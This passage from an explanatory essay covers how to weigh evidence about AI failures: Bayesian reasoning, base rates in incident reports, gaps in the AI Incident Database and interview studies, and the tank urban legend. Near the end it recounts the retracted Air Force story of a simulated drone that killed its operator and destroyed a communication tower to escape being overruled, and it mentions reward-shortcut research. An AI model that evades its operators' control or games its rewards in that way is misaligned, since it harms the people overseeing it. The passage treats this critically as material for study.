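Nobody knows how often engineers wrongly blame short evaluations. If they do it 30% of the time when the claim is false, the first engineer's statement raises belief in the claim from 30% to 53%. If they do it 70% of the time, belief rises only to 33%. A reader would probably have to accept that whole range.

Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this weakness, saying that numbers can make vague judgments look precise and that giving a range only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. In their experience, a day or two of intensive training is not enough to learn the method, and people's reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their appendix on the Chilean reform covers only six pieces of evidence, yet it is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. Bennett suggests doing the full calculation only for the few most important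 pieces of evidence. Bennett, Fairfield and Charman have since defended the approach in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) against other methodologists' doubts about its benefits and drawbacks.

The choice of starting belief can be just as arbitrary, so the appendix tries three. One gives all four explanations of the reform an equal chance, and another is that of a hypothetical sceptic who gives the researchers' favoured explanation a 0.0003% chance. A developer reviewing its own incident could similarly ask what starting belief a critic would need to stay unconvinced.

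The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Suppose a manager and an outside researcher disagree about the chatbot. They may find that they agree about the engineer's honesty and differ only on how often people blame a short evaluation regardless of the facts, a question someone could then investigate.

### Sixteen reports out of twenty

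Because single accounts are weak evidence, researchers often collect many. Suppose they gather 20 incident reports from different AI companies, and 16 name time pressure as a contributing factor. To judge whether haste causes incidents, they also need to know how many of the launches that went well were rushed. If that share was also 80%, the reports would be little evidence that it does.

Suppose that the 20 incidents came from 1,000 launches. If 80% of the uneventful launches were rushed, the full picture looks like this:

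| | Incident | No incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed launches | 16 | 784 | 2% |
| Unhurried launches | 4 | 196 | 2% |

Time pressure made no difference to the rate of incidents. If only 40% of the uneventful launches had been rushed, though, incidents would have followed 3.9% of rushed launches and 0.7% of unhurried ones. The 20 reports would be the same in both cases, so the researchers can't tell which case is true without also looking at launches that went well.

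This applies to every factor reviewers commonly find, such as poor communication, unclear responsibility or a missed alert. These are normal in large organisations, so anyone who looks for them after an incident will usually find them. Richard Cook argues that complex systems always contain minor faults, which would lead us to expect the same thing.

A comparison has to measure both groups in the same way, and interviews do this badly. Engineers who have just been through an incident have gone over the preceding weeks many times and will remember if evaluation was rushed, while those whose launch went smoothly may have forgotten. Medical researchers call this recall bias and encounter it when they ask patients and healthy people about past habits. Comparing the planned and actual days of evaluation in each project's calendar would be better.

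Even a clear difference would not prove that haste was the cause. Companies may hurry most with their newest models, which could be riskier at any speed. If they instead rush mainly small updates, haste could make each launch more dangerous and the two rates could still be equal. Bennett recommends comparing pairs of cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause, and using process tracing within each case to check that the cause led to the outcome. An AI company could compare a rushed update of its chatbot with an unhurried one from the same year.

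### Who is missing

Collections of accounts also leave out everyone who did not give one. In the AI Incident Database, 5.8% of newer incidents are marked as having an official response, and even that figure is too high. Richards and colleagues read all 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five met the database's own definition of an official public response from whoever built or deployed the system. Many of the rest recorded statements by victims, campaigners or legislators. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often blamed the user or another company.

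One of the five official responses came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another came from the operator of a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies in these cases could hardly have denied what had happened. They promised to improve but did not say what they had learned, so their responses contain almost nothing useful for studying the causes of AI failures.

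Organisations that are easy to identify were not especially likely to respond. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of the incidents in the database, but in only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. The database is also selective because it relies on news reports, almost all in English, and the press prefers surprising or controversial stories. Richards and colleagues warn that such data generally reflect who reports incidents more than how often incidents occur. For example, seven entries concern police use of one gunshot detector, and a small team of editors submitted many of those reports.

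Interview studies also have gaps, because they include only people who agree to talk. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, researchers wrote to 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13. They added five people from their own contacts and dropped two whose answers were not useful, leaving 16 participants. Users who volunteer an hour to talk about the risks of AI may well be more worried about them than the 98% who were not interviewed. A practitioner who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or whose mistake is now the subject of a court case, is unlikely to volunteer.

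### Interviews set against incident records

The same study lets readers compare what developers talk about with what reaches the public record. The researchers sorted the concerns raised in the interviews into categories, then applied those categories to 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. An incident could belong to more than one category.

| Type of failure | Developers who raised it (of 16) | Recorded incidents (of 874) |
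|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 81% | 32% |
| Unreliable or fragile model | 50% | 50% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 50% | 2% |
| Flaws in the data used for fine-tuning | 44% | 8% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 38% | 31% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 28% |

One of the widest gaps is for leaks, which half the developers mentioned but which account for only about one incident in fifty. This doesn't mean the developers worry too much, because many leaks may go unreported. A reporter can see a car run a red light, but may never learn that a model has repeated somebody's bank details to a stranger. Developers' precautions may also have prevented many leaks. Either explanation would produce this gap, so we can't tell from the gap alone which is right.

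The exact match on reliability also doesn't mean that the two sources confirm each other. The first column counts people who raised a concern, whether or not they had seen it happen, while the second counts events. The systems were different too. About 81% of the interviewed developers worked with language, but only 38% of the recorded incidents involved it. Many of the recorded reliability failures, such as mistakes by self-driving cars, were of a kind that few of the developers would have met.

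The comparison is more useful for showing what each source misses. At most four in ten developers raised irresponsible use, and the 86 practitioners in a separate survey rated it the least important concern, at 4.21 out of 5. Yet it appears in nearly a third of the incidents, including one in which an automated system dismissed employees without human review. A company that relied only on its developers to identify risks would probably give too little thought to how customers use the product.

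For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' question site, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviews added a variety of faults that had not appeared in the written records. The team then surveyed 21 other developers, and for 13 of the 15 fault categories, at least half said they had encountered such faults. The list predates today's large language models and AI agents, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

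It is still good evidence that interviews can identify faults. A researcher needs only one practitioner who has really encountered a fault to list it, and 20 people with different jobs will have encountered many. Listing faults is much easier than estimating how common they are, which depends heavily on who is interviewed, or establishing what caused one in a particular system.

### Stories that everyone has heard

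A large collection of accounts sometimes contains only one independent account, or none. For decades, machine learning teachers and writers have told a story about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly in tests but failed in use. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

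The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict one another on basic details and almost never give a source. The earliest full version he found dates from 1992. He thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether some early research might have had a problem of this kind. If he is right, people were retelling Fredkin's question as a real failure by 1992.

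Hearing the story from ten lecturers is weak evidence that it happened, though it may make the story feel well established. Lecturers repeat it because it is short, memorable and makes a useful point. They would do so whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio of each retelling is close to 1. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that entering the same fact into Bayes' rule twice leaves the result unchanged, because "X and X" means no more than "X". In practice, it is hard to notice that the fact is the same when each speaker has added a new detail.

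Press coverage creates the same risk. When Richards and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database, it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with up to 58 reports on a single incident. A reader who counted each report as a separate incident would count some events dozens of times.

A more recent story spread much faster. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that a human operator sometimes refused it permission to strike, and that the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News organisations around the world reported the story as a test that had taken place.

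Within days, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that there had been no simulation, only a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied having run a simulation. The original account had looked excellent by the standards readers usually apply to testimony. A named officer with direct responsibility for the subject had given a detailed sequence of events that did not flatter his employer.

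When an account is withdrawn, a reader should return to the confidence they had before reading it. If they went from 30% to 63% confident that a system trained in this way would turn on its operator, they should go back to 30%, because a test that never took place is not evidence either way. Hamilton added that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know it. A reader can give that some weight as an expert's opinion about what a system might do. Better evidence that models exploit flaws in their rewards comes from completed experiments, such as Anthropic's on models that learned to take shortcuts.
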